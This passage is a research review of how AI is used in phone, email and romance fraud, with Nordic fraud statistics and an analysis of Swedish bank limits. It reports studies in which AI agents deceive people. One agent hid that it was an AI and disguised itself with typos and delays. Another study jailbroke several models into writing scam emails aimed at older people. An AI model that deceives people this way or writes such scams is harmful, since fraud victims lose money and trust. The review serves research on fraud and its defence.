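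Many frauds don't need a cloned voice. Customers don't know what their bank's security staff sound like, so any fluent, confident voice will do. Cloning matters most when the criminal poses as someone the victim knows, such as a grandchild or a boss. For fake bank calls, it matters more whether a machine can hold the conversation.

### What people do when an AI caller asks for something

Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call, made by a human or one of several AI voice systems, and said whether they would do as the caller asked. 16.5% said they would or might, and the share reached 36% when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Because the situation was imagined and the figures include people who were unsure, they are probably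 better evidence of which scams work best than of how many people would pay.

The best AI voices were about as persuasive as the human ones. How persuasive people found the caller predicted compliance better than any other factor, including how human the voice sounded. A human voice asking for donations did nearly as well as the cloned voice of a relative, which also suggests that the caller's story matters more than the voice technology.

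AI callers differ from human ones mainly in cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scam caller on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. Developing the system would cost about $16,000, so a criminal would need most of a year of non-stop calling, or longer, to recover the money. The estimate for humans looks too pessimistic, given how much the caller sentenced in Copenhagen in July 2026 was bringing in. But even small hourly profits add up when one criminal can run hundreds of calls at once.

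*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people spoke to an AI caller. The researchers built the caller from ordinary commercial services that turned the victim's speech into text, wrote a reply with a language model, and spoke it over the phone. They recruited 240 English speakers to play a secretary at an invented company and take three calls. Two calls were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to get the chief executive's phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. All the information was fictitious.

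The AI got the information from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. Warnings made people less likely to give it away. Of the 60 people whom the researchers had told only to be professional, 46 gave it away, compared with 20 of the 60 who had heard that criminals had already targeted the company by phone. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

Of the 116 people who did not give the information, 48 offered to pass the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email, so they never had to decide whether the caller was lying. This is much like the Danish police's advice to hang up and call the bank's main number.

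The experiment had no human caller for comparison, so it can't show whether AI is better or worse than a person at deceiving people. The participants had nothing to lose, and someone playing a secretary may try harder to be helpful than someone protecting their own account. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to real calls.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested cloned voices on seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair lent their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice which appeared to come from the speaker's own number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive, particularly for family emergencies, and the only immediate defence they could think of was an agreed codeword. The sample was small and the findings rely on participants' own accounts, so the study gives no reliable success rate. It suggests that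 knowing someone well is weak protection when a scam call also appears to come from their number.

### Emails written for one person

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment to compare AI-personalised phishing with other kinds. It covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. For 3,310 of them, software searched the web for the person's email address, summarised the results and wrote a matching email, such as a conference invitation. This cost about three cents per email. Other employees received a generic phishing email written by a person or by AI. A security researcher also wrote personal emails to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each.

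The AI's personalized emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with 4.1% for the generic email written by a person and 3.7% for the generic one written by AI. The AI's advantage therefore came from adapting the message to the recipient rather than from better writing alone. Adapting messages this way used to take too much time to do thousands of times.

The real advantage is probably closer to twofold than threefold. Most of the generic emails went to employees the web search had found nothing about, and those people may differ from the rest. Among employees with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on the generic emails, depending on the group. Each rate is based on only about 100 people, so the comparison is rough.

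Before the German trial, Fred Heiding led two smaller experiments on phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4, and *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested newer models that researched each target automatically. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked a link.

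| Experiment | People | Ordinary phishing | AI-written | Written with human expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised emails | 7,741 | 4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

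Click rates can't be compared between rows, because the emails and recipients differed. The German employees had also received a warning and training material a week before the phishing emails started. AI trailed the experts in the first row, matched them in the second and trailed them again in the third. The last result doesn't mean that AI got worse, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used free models on their own computers, which they regard as a lower limit on what criminals could do. The click rate for the human-written emails comes from 24 clicks on 99 emails, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's 10%.

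Other field trials have mostly found AI as good as people at generic phishing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measured both clicks and entered login details at a large university, and found AI emails as effective as professionally written ones. Czybik and colleagues also cite a trial with almost 37,000 recipients, in which click rates passed 30% at some smaller companies.

The German trial is also relevant to the worry that open public registers help fraudsters. Around 12–13% of employees with little or moderate public information clicked on the AI's personal emails, but those with the most information clicked much less often. The AI model made poorer use of long profiles, and well-known academics may be warier. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on workplace phishing, notes that a wrong or unusual detail can also expose a message. A few accurate facts seem to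 be enough, and Sweden's open registers provide them in a form that leaves little room for error.

How suspicious an email looks also depends on how personal it is. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails based on public social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails. Among the AI emails, the more personalised ones seemed less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). The study did not test whether participants would click.

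Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. The experiment had no younger group and no emails written by people, so it doesn't show that older people are easier to fool or that AI made the emails more convincing. The volunteers knew they were taking part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

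Heiding and Lermen asked six leading AI models to write scam emails aimed at older people. They tried four approaches, such as claiming to be a university researcher. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing to help. Each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time with at least one approach.

### A week of conversation

Trust in strangers should matter most in romance fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues recruited volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda that was based on real scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a scammer would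 recommend.

Ten of the 22 people who finished the study installed the app the AI suggested, and four installed the one the human suggested. They also trusted the AI more than the human, particularly on emotional questions, and sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described it as "a very good listener". A single instruction was enough to make the agent hide that it was an AI. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger models.

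The result is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the difference comes down to six people and the AI recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app. The human partners were university employees with six hours' training who chatted as part of their job. A real scammer has months of practice and far stronger motives, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The AI's patience is probably still an advantage, because it can give every victim its full attention.

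Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust by text. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI, and managers left the final step, taking the money, to their most skilled staff.

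### Which warning signs are left

AI removes most of the signs that people learned to look for. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, language models make fewer obvious grammar and spelling mistakes while keeping small imperfections that make a message seem authentic. Voice software can produce a chosen accent. Gressel and colleagues' agent disguised itself by adding typos, splitting long messages into several short ones, waiting before answering and going offline at night. A synthetic voice also hides nervousness, removing the vocal cues that seemed to help Carter and Weber's high trusters.

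AI callers still have flaws. The one tested by Figueiredo and colleagues often interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That is risky advice for bank customers because it gives a skilled fraudster more time to persuade them. Better software will also remove these flaws, so they are a poor basis for public advice.

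However good the voice is, a scam still has warning signs that don't depend on judging the speaker. A fake bank employee must eventually ask for a code, an approval or a transfer. The money has to go to an account the criminal can reach, so the payee is still wrong. The criminal usually also rushes the customer, because a customer with an hour to spare can ring the bank.

*SoK* warns, however, that recognising phishing doesn't necessarily stop someone from clicking, sharing information or paying. It also points out that spotting an AI author is different from spotting deceit. Companies increasingly use AI voices for ordinary customer service, so an artificial voice will soon be poor evidence of fraud.

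AI may make the biggest difference in small languages, where people have had some protection because fluent callers are expensive to hire. Software that speaks good Danish would remove that protection, however trusting Danes are.

### Can software detect the fakes?

Software can detect cloned speech in two main ways. It can look for a watermark, an inaudible signal added by the company that generated the voice. Without a watermark, it has to look for small inconsistencies in the sound. Watermarks help only if every voice generator uses them, and Barrington and colleagues expect scammers to move to services that don't.

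Detectors can outperform people on some features of speech, but most analyze a recording after the call. A detector that listened live would raise privacy problems and would need to be extremely accurate. If 100 of every 100,000 calls used a cloned voice, a detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Customers would soon learn to ignore it. Farid, one of the three researchers, has these doubts even though he co-founded a company that develops such detection tools.

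Detectors learn from examples, so one trained mainly on English may do worse on Danish or on unfamiliar speakers. None of these studies reports accuracy in a Nordic language. Nordic banks and phone companies would need to test a detector on local calls before relying on it.

Software does better with individual emails. In the 2024 experiment with 101 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails and raised few false alarms. Heiding and Lermen argue that criminals can use the same models to rewrite an email until it passes. Long conversations are harder to screen. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance-scam chats from Gressel and colleagues' study, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

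### No test of trust, and none in a Nordic language

None of these experiments used Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Finnish or Icelandic, and none compared countries by how much their people trust strangers. Most participants lived in the United States, Britain or Germany, where a far smaller share of people trust strangers than in the Nordic countries. Gressel and colleagues measured participants' general trust before counting who installed the app, but 22 people are too few to show whether trusting people complied more often.

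These results may not carry over to Icelandic. Developers have far fewer recordings of Icelandic than of English to train their software on, so Icelandic clones may sound worse. But Lavan and colleagues found that their British listeners judged British-accented voices, real or artificial, to be more human than American ones. A good clone with a local accent could therefore be more convincing than one in a foreign language or accent.

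The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could play the same scam calls, translated and recorded to the same standard, to people in Denmark and Italy, and ask each listener the usual question about trust. If 16.5% of Italians complied, the rate from Heiding and colleagues, and Danes were a fifth more likely to comply, at 19.8%, the study would need about 2,100 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

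## Has AI made fraud worse in the Nordic countries?

Banks and police in the Nordic countries report that criminals use AI, mainly to write and translate messages, chat with victims and identify their relatives. None of them has measured how much fraud this adds. Banks see more attempted fraud each year, yet losses in Sweden and Norway fell while AI tools were improving quickly. AI may help fraudsters more in small languages such as Icelandic, which few of them used to know well, but there is little direct evidence of that.

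### What banks and police have seen

In its May 2026 assessment, Finance Sweden, which represents Swedish banks, reports that some fraudsters already run automated conversations on social media and in chat apps. It also sees signs that they use AI to look up the first names of victims' parents and siblings. Such details help in scams like the "child SMS", in which a fraudster poses as the victim's child and texts to ask for money. These messages increasingly contain the child's real name, though a criminal could also find that by hand.

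Swedish banks still see few AI videos used in fraud. They treat cloned voices mainly as a future risk to companies, since a fraudster could pose as the chief executive, call an employee and order an urgent payment. They also expect phone and text scams to use better language and grow in scale.

Norwegian banks describe more advanced uses of AI, according to Finans Norge's *Norske bankers bekjempelse av svindel* (2026). They see online advertisements with doctored clips of celebrities, and fake Teams meetings in which fraudsters use an AI voice or video to pose as a manager. These meetings are the closest thing Nordic banks report to the cloned voices that fooled listeners in experiments. But Finans Norge doesn't give the number of meetings or the sums lost. Its separate entry on executive fraud describes forged and manipulated emails and doesn't mention AI, so the fake meetings are probably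 still the exception.

Norwegian police make broader claims. Politiet's *Nyhetsbrev Næringslivskontakten mai 2026* (2026), a police newsletter for businesses, states that criminals increasingly use AI for fraud in Norway and abroad. NCIS's *Cybercrime 2026* (2026), from Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service, lists translation, forgery and the choice of targets among the tasks AI has automated. It describes audio and video deception as "far more convincing" than it was until recently. However, most of the NCIS report's claims about AI come from a chapter on international trends, and the report's paragraph on digital fraud in Norway doesn't mention AI.

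Niko Saxholm, head of security at Finance Finland, says that AI lets criminals mass-produce fake profiles and phishing messages in fluent Finnish. Phishing was the largest category of attempted fraud in Finland in 2025, with attempts totalling €53.1 million against almost 17,000 people. The published figures don't show whether phishing grew as the Finnish in the messages improved. Until 2025, Finance Finland counted "safe account" calls as phishing, but it now lists them separately, with €38.4 million in attempts.

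Fraud that uses AI is hard to count because AI rarely leaves a trace that a victim would notice. Someone who reports a phishing email in correct Finnish can't tell whether a Finn or a language model wrote it. Finance Sweden expects that banks will find it harder to determine whether a defrauded customer was dealing with a real person. Fraud statistics also group cases by type, such as fake invoices or romance scams, rather than by the software used.

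### Have the forecasts come true?

In January 2024, people across Denmark received automated calls in English from a voice that claimed to be from the Danish police, said their name had come up in a criminal case and asked them to press 1 (The Local, *Hang up Danish police warn against English robot voice phone scam*, 2024). Danish security experts feared that calls in the cloned voices of relatives could become a serious problem within months (Digi.no, *Frykter bølge av «Vishing»-svindel i løpet av få måneder*, undated). The Digi.no article is probably from early 2024, since it describes the English calls as recent.

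Danish figures for the next two years show no such wave. Reports to the police's cybercrime centre, NCIK, reached a record 39,670 in 2024 but fell by 27% in 2025, mainly because people reported fewer fraudulent text messages, according to its *Årsrapport om it-relateret økonomisk kriminalitet anmeldt i 2025*. Danish banks also recorded just over half as many cases of online banking fraud in 2025 as in 2023. These totals could still hide a few dozen calls made with cloned voices.

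Økokrim and its partners made a stronger forecast in the 2024 joint Nordic police assessment, that AI was likely to "exponentially increase" the volume, sophistication and complexity of online fraud. Swedish police registered only 1% more fraud offences in 2025 than in 2024. The value of attempted fraud grew much faster, by 38% in Finland. The Norwegian bank DNB reported a 30% rise, to NOK 3.3 billion, in *Financial Peace of Mind*. At those rates the value of attempts would double every two to three years, so the police may yet be right. But one year of growth is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

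Banks' counts of fraud attempts are also a poor measure of cheap mass calling. DNB handled 9,970 attempts in 2025, averaging about NOK 330,000 (€28,000) each, so its count, like the Finnish one, evidently leaves out calls that people hung up on.

Tieto's *FinCrime Insights* (2026) reports 8% fewer phishing cases in 2025 and 33% more cases of social manipulation, a category that includes romance scams, fake investments and texts from people posing as the victim's child. Tieto, formerly Tietoevry, monitors payments for banks in the Nordic region and four other European countries. A simpler explanation than AI is that fraudsters are moving away from stealing logins as logins become harder to steal. AI makes the long, personal conversations that manipulation scams need easier to hold, but it also makes phishing emails easier to produce, and phishing fell.

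In its one forecast about voices, NCIS sees an "even chance" that synthetic voices will work as well as human ones in vishing, depending on how realistic they are. That looks cautious beside the laboratory results, in which the best AI callers were about as persuasive as people. The forecast concerns criminals who phone employees to get into a company's computer systems, and NCIS knows of no such intrusion in Norway that began with a phone call. NCIS also expects careless use of AI to expose some offenders, especially those with only basic technical skills.

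### Surveys of worry

People in the Nordic countries are worried about AI fraud. In a survey by Nordea, a large Nordic bank, people in Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden ranked it harder to defend against than any other kind of scam. RegTech Analyst's *Survey shows growing AI fraud fears in Nordic countries* (2025) reports that almost half of Swedes and more than 40% of Norwegians feared that advanced technology would increase the risk of fraud. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 1,000 people in each country in June 2025.

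Concern in the Nordea survey was highest among women aged 35 to 64, while Tieto found that men over 60 were the most overrepresented victims of manipulation scams. The findings don't cover exactly the same crimes, but they suggest that the people most worried about AI are not those most at risk.

In the YouGov survey, 16% of Swedish respondents said that they or a family member had been victims of fraud or identity theft in the past year, the highest share since the survey began in 2023. Swedish police, by contrast, estimated that criminals earned less from fraud in 2025 than in either of the two previous years. Both findings could be right if more people are losing smaller amounts. Memory and publicity also affect survey answers, and the question covers whole families.

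Bank managers are also pessimistic. In BioCatch's *Nordic banking leaders report increasing fraud losses* (2026), a survey of 100 people who lead fraud and compliance teams at Nordic banks, 67% believed that losses at their bank were increasing, and 39% put them at more than $25 million a year. If those 39 people worked at different banks, the banks would lose at least $975 million a year between them, about twice what all payment firms in the five countries reported to the European authorities for 2024. Several respondents probably work at the same bank, or count losses that payment statistics leave out, such as fraudulent loans. The survey is newer than most official figures, so it may also reflect a recent increase that they don't yet show.

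All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, and Tietoevry, which commissioned the YouGov survey, sells fraud monitoring. Nordea has less to gain from alarming people, but it benefits when customers are careful because banks bear some of the losses. These interests affect which questions the companies ask and which results they publicise, though they don't make the answers false. None of the surveys measured how often criminals used AI.

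### Why AI might matter more in small languages

The English calls to Danes in 2024 show how language can protect people. Criminals already had automated callers, but someone who claims to be Danish police and speaks English with a foreign accent is hard to believe. But language barriers are steadily falling, partly because of AI, according to *Cyberkriminalitet 2025* (2025), the previous year's edition of the report by Norway's NCIS, known in Norwegian as Kripos.

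An example with invented numbers shows why the effect could be larger for Danish than for English. Suppose one scam call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in €1,500, so the average call earns €1.50. A call by a person costs €0.50 in English but €2 in Danish, because Danish speakers are scarcer. An automated call costs €0.10 in either language. English calls were therefore already profitable, while Danish calls become profitable only with automation.

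| Invented example | Calls in English | Calls in Danish |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per call | €1.50 | €1.50 |
| Profit with a human caller | €1.00 | −€0.50 |
| Profit with an automated caller | €1.40 | €1.40 |

Automation makes scam calls in Danish profitable, whereas calls in English already were and become only somewhat more so. Danish calls that nobody would have made before are now worth making, even if the software is much less convincing than a human caller. At €0.10 a call, it breaks even if one call in 15,000 succeeds, a fifteenth of the human success rate.

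The example suggests that adapting the software to a small language could pay for itself. If a gang spent €15,000 on an Icelandic version, it would recover the money after about 10,700 calls, or one for every 36 Icelanders. Human callers have to speak Icelandic, so a gang that relies on them can recruit only from a population of under 400,000 and the few foreigners who speak the language well.

### Iceland lost two protections

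Iceland seems to be the obvious place to test the argument, because its language is among the smallest in Europe with a modern banking system. For years, capital controls also protected it from fraud. Iceland imposed these limits on moving money out of the country after its banks collapsed in 2008, and lifted most of them in 2017. Arion Bank's *Cyber security*, an undated page for customers, says fraud has grown significantly in recent years, "particularly now that capital controls and language barriers no longer hinder criminals".

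The bank doesn't try to separate the two causes, and doing so may be impossible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clumsy message succeeds once in 20,000 times and a fluent one once in 1,000. A gang gets €150 out of the country per victim with capital controls and €1,500 without them. Each message costs €0.20, including the work of finding targets and moving the money. Ending the controls alone brings the average return on a message to €0.075, and better Icelandic alone brings it to €0.15, so neither change covers the cost. With both, the average return is €1.50 and the fraud becomes profitable. Because both changes are necessary in this example, there is no sensible way to say what share of the increase in fraud either one caused.

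The timing might help a little, because the controls ended about five years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If fraud had jumped in 2017 and then levelled off, AI would look unimportant. Checking this would require yearly figures based on a consistent definition of fraud, with the language of each scam recorded, but Arion Bank gives neither figures nor dates.

The other evidence from Iceland is sparse. In December 2023, Iceland's computer emergency team, CERT-IS, warned of calls that tried to get people to approve access to their online bank with their electronic ID. Its director said there had not been many, although such scams were well known abroad (Iceland Monitor, *Scammers trying to get ID information*, 2023). So six years after capital controls ended, a scam that was routine in Sweden was still fairly new in Iceland. This fits the idea that language protected Icelanders from phone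 scams for longer than the controls did, but gangs may also target small countries later.

By spring 2025 the problem was larger. In two and a half months, fraudsters took about ISK 100 million (€700,000) from people and companies, according to the Icelandic Police's *Police warn of repeated attempts at fraud* (2025). Some fraudsters called from numbers that looked Icelandic. In January 2026 the EBA published a warning in Icelandic about AI voices that imitate bank staff, friends and relatives (*Stafræn fjársvik og svindl í heimi gervigreindar*, 2026), but it is general European advice and doesn't show that Icelanders have received such calls.

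### What counts against the language argument

The main weakness of the argument is that language didn't keep out the people behind one of the most damaging types of fraud, though it may have kept out foreign call centres. Nordic police found that many of the callers are Nordic citizens who already speak the language. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are also similar enough for gangs to recruit across borders, as the case of the Swede charged in Copenhagen suggests.

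Scam calls made by people in Danish are evidently profitable too, contrary to the invented example. A caller sentenced by a Copenhagen court in July 2026 brought in about DKK 330,000 (€44,000) a month. At €1.50 a call, that would have taken almost 30,000 calls a month. If the caller made 100 calls every working day, each call brought in about €20 and cost the employer about €5 in wages. A skilled caller who picks victims carefully brings in far more per call than random dialling would.

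Scammers can already reach Danish victims without AI, but AI would make it profitable to call people whom a skilled human wouldn't bother with, such as those with small savings. Finance Sweden reports that the group of victims is widening to include younger people, and that the average loss from a vishing scam in 2025 was the lowest since 2017. Cheap automated calls would produce both effects. However, police attribute the fall in fraudsters' earnings mainly to measures the banks took, and Finance Sweden doesn't connect the younger victims with AI.

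The history of vishing in Sweden also suggests that fraudsters can do a great deal of damage without AI. Reported offences rose from 5,285 in 2019 to 32,844 in 2025, but the number has hardly changed in the past two years, so most of the rise came before software could plausibly hold a phone conversation in Swedish. While AI voices improved, criminals' earnings from vishing fell by about 60%.

Norwegian losses also fell, by a third in a year. Losses might have fallen further without AI, but any increase it caused must have been smaller than the decrease from other causes.

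Losses rose in Finland and Estonia, as the language argument predicts. Their languages are unrelated to the Scandinavian ones and much harder for a Swede or a Dane to learn, and criminals' new fluency in Estonian is one of the explanations for Estonia's jump in 2025. Norwegian has about as many speakers as Finnish, so the size of the language can't be the whole explanation. A Finnish gang has fewer neighbours to recruit than a Norwegian one, which can hire Swedes and Danes, so software that speaks good Finnish may be worth more to criminals than software that speaks good Norwegian. Two countries are too few to test this, and they differ from Sweden and Norway in many other ways, including how their banks and phone companies respond to fraud.

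## Did bank limits and call filters cut losses?

Phone fraudsters in Sweden took 58% less money in 2025 than in 2023, most likely because banks made it harder for customers to send large sums quickly. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because the police and phone companies acted at about the same time. Phone companies in Finland and Norway also block huge numbers of scam calls, but nobody seems to have measured how much money this saves.

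### Vishing in Sweden since 2017

Sweden is the best place to test bank limits because the police have estimated criminals' earnings from vishing every year since 2017, and the banks launched a joint programme against it in May 2024. The table shows the estimates Finance Sweden published in 2026.

| Year | Proceeds from vishing, SEK million | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15.7 | |
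| 2018 | 259.3 | 17 times as much |
| 2019 | 112.8 | −56% |
| 2020 | 161.3 | +43% |
| 2021 | 345.7 | +114% |
| 2022 | 626.0 | +81% |
| 2023 | 712.8 | +14% |
| 2024 | 428.1 | −40% |
| 2025 | 301.9 | −29% |

The Swedish Police Authority (Polismyndigheten) report *Brottsvinsterna för bedrägeribrottsligheten 2025* (2026) estimates vishing losses for the last three years at 708, 425 and 320 million, a 55% fall. Police analysts calculate the average loss from all vishing reports and multiply it by the number of offences. They give a margin of error of 5%, but the estimate covers only reported crimes.

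Vishing proceeds had halved once before, between 2018 and 2019, without a joint bank programme, and then rose for four years.

Police registered 32,844 vishing offences in 2025, so criminals earned an average of about SEK 9,200 (€820) per offence. That average is misleading because most of the reports seem to concern failed attempts. Polismyndigheten counted 25,199 reports of attempted vishing that year. The total almost certainly includes them, because Polismyndigheten's previous report, *Brottsvinsterna för bedrägeribrottsligheten 2024* (2025), shows completed frauds separately from all reported ones. Subtracting the attempts from the total therefore gives an estimate of completed offences. The same subtraction works for 2022, using the total in Polismyndigheten's *Budskap* (2023), a briefing on phone fraud against older people.

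| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported vishing offences | 21,582 | 32,844 |
| Reports of failed attempts | 14,994 | 25,199 |
| Completed offences (the difference) | about 6,600 | about 7,600 |
| Proceeds, SEK million | 626 | 302 |
| Average per completed offence | about SEK 95,000 | about SEK 39,500 |

On these figures, Swedish phone fraudsters succeeded slightly more often in 2025 than in 2022 but took less than half as much on average. The comparison with 2023, the peak year, is rougher. It assumes that about 32,800 offences were reported that year too, because Finance Sweden describes the number of reports as largely unchanged over the past two years. On that assumption, there were about 12,300 completed offences in 2023, and both their number and the average loss have since fallen by roughly a third.

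Fraud reports peak when the media cover fraud heavily, according to Polismyndigheten's *NBC nationell lägesbild december 2024* (2025). Some of the increase in failed attempts therefore probably comes from people reporting calls they would once have ignored, so the increase doesn't prove that Swedes are better at spotting scams.

### What the banks changed

The board of Finance Sweden agreed on the programme in December 2023, after a steep rise in vishing, and worked out the measures with the police. Banks had until the end of 2025 to introduce them. Each bank chose its own combination, and the details are secret so that criminals can't plan around them. A bank with a strict limit on one product may need fewer other measures, while another may set a looser limit but consider whom the customer has paid before.

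The most important measure was probably a limit on how much a customer can send. Suppose a customer has SEK 300,000 in savings and a limit of SEK 20,000 a day. A caller who keeps the customer frightened for one afternoon gets SEK 20,000 instead of all the savings. Customers can usually raise the limit, and a caller can tell them to do so, so banks also have to secure any change to the limit. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation also includes spending limits, with a cooling-off period after a customer raises one.

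Delaying a payment gives the bank time to examine it before it leaves the account, and the customer time to calm down, ring the bank or talk to a relative. Delays work best against callers who depend on panic.

Two-person approval, which banks call duality, requires a second person to agree before a payment goes through. The government's summary, *Presentationsbilder från pressbriefing om arbetet mot bedrägerier den 2 september 2025* (2025), lists approval by a trusted person among the measures against fraud. Banks offer duality to all corporate customers, but some don't use it, and Finance Sweden warns that the second person sometimes signs out of habit.

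The programme also told banks to block spoofing of their numbers on calls and texts. That removes one reason to believe the caller, but it doesn't protect victims who don't check the number.

Banks also improved their monitoring for unusual payments, in some cases with AI. It can react to a new payee, an odd amount or an unusual time, none of which depends on what the caller said. But banks see less when a customer pays through another company's app. The programme also covered stricter issuing of BankID, checks on new products, and information for customers.

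Some of the planned measures had made little difference by September 2025. Bankföreningen's *Bankernas åtgärder för att motverka bedrägerier samt andra behov av åtgärder* (2025), a set of slides that Finance Sweden published under its Swedish name, lists three:

- Banks had tested a way to shut people who misuse Swish, Sweden's mobile payment app, out of it, but were still waiting for a decision from the privacy authority.
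- Every bank could block a person's BankID but rarely did, because it cuts people off from so much of daily life.
- Five banks shared the names of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, but only once a month.

Criminals can move money through several accounts in a day, so a monthly list is too slow. Finance Sweden reports that when one bank discovers criminals, they quickly move to another. Police registered 95,000 people as suspected of fraud between 2022 and 2025, so the supply of willing account holders seems large.

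### How much credit the banks deserve

Finance Sweden cites the police as saying that the banks' programme is the main reason for the fall. The police's published views are more mixed. In January 2025 they said limits in Swish and closer monitoring of transactions were the probable cause. In a report in early February they also credited technology companies, phone operators and online marketplaces, and suggested that the unstable economy might have played a part. In April 2026 they concluded that nobody can say with scientific precision which measures mattered, because several organisations acted in parallel and there was no control group.

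The other efforts were substantial. Police ran operations against vishing that led to prosecutions in Sweden and abroad, and exchanged information with the large banks through the Samlit partnership. Investigative journalists covered the gangs, and the telecom regulator introduced rules against spoofing during 2024. The financial regulator thinks customers have become more aware of fraud, and gives this as a likely cause alongside the banks' limits and delays.

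The timing doesn't show whether the measures cut losses either. According to Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026), the full Swedish version of the regulator's report, the value of payment fraud peaked in the second half of 2023 and has fallen steadily since. The fall began before the banks presented their programme in May 2024, but they had already started to introduce the measures by then.

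The best evidence that the limits cut losses is that the largest losses fell most. In 2023, 87 people lost more than SEK 1 million each to vishing, for a total of SEK 189 million. In 2025, 28 people lost that much, for a total of SEK 40 million. These very large losses fell by 79%, while all smaller vishing losses together fell by 46%. A limit should have this effect, because it can prevent most of a million-kronor loss but hardly affects a loss of SEK 10,000. Arrests or greater public caution would be more likely to reduce the number of victims at every level of loss.

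The regulator's payment data show a similar pattern. Payment firms recorded almost 143,000 fraudulent payments in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier, but their total value fell by 36% to just under SEK 575 million.

Other frauds serve as a rough control group. Proceeds from online fraud with stolen card details, which ceilings on transfers should barely affect, fell only from SEK 344 million in 2023 to SEK 334 million in 2025, so criminals were not giving up on fraud in general. But investment fraud fell by 27% in 2024, before the banks had a programme aimed at it. Either the new ceilings also limited those payments, as Finance Sweden had expected, or something else was reducing both vishing and investment fraud. In the second case, the programme explains only the part of the 40% fall in vishing that exceeds this shared decline.

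### Where the criminals went

Criminals who earn less from one kind of fraud can switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. If they do, a fall in vishing overstates the benefit to the public. The table shows the police estimates for the main types of fraud.

| Proceeds, SEK million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vishing | 619 | 708 | 425 | 320 |
| Investment fraud | 1,239 | 2,325 | 1,701 | 1,596 |
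| Romance fraud | 609 | 470 | 372 | 551 |
| Posing as a company executive | 237 | 329 | 242 | 214 |
| Loans in another person's name | 414 | 114 | 274 | 269 |
| All fraud | 5,830 | 7,477 | 6,293 | 5,692 |

Finance Sweden says it introduced its second programme, from May 2025, because investment and romance scams increased in 2024, but police estimate that the proceeds of both fell that year. Romance fraud rose by 48% in 2025, which is consistent with fraudsters switching to it from other scams, but it remained below its 2022 level.

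Loans in other people's names more than doubled after 2023, although 2023 was an unusually low year. Advertisement fraud, which mostly involves fake sellers, also more than doubled in 2025. The police table lists it at SEK 302 million, but its percentages and total fit a figure of about 236 million.

Between 2023 and 2025, fraudsters made about SEK 390 million less from vishing and roughly SEK 450–500 million more from the types of fraud that grew. The increase was large enough to offset the whole loss from vishing, but nothing shows that the same people were behind both. People who forge loan applications, for example, may never have committed vishing.

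Total proceeds still fell by about SEK 1.8 billion, so displacement didn't cancel the improvement. But vishing accounts for only about a fifth of that fall. Half of the fall came from a catch-all category that includes forged documents, unpaid private loans and repairs that nobody carried out. The fall in total fraud is therefore much weaker evidence that the banks' programme worked than the fall in vishing is.

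Very large losses have returned in other forms. In 2025, 371 victims lost more than SEK 1 million each, almost the same number as in 2023. Together they lost about SEK 1.5 billion, up from 1.3 billion. Of the 2025 victims, 265 lost their money to investment fraud. Investment fraudsters may stay in contact with a victim for months, so a daily limit slows them down but doesn't stop them. In the invented example, a fraudster who keeps the customer's trust for 15 days gets the whole SEK 300,000.

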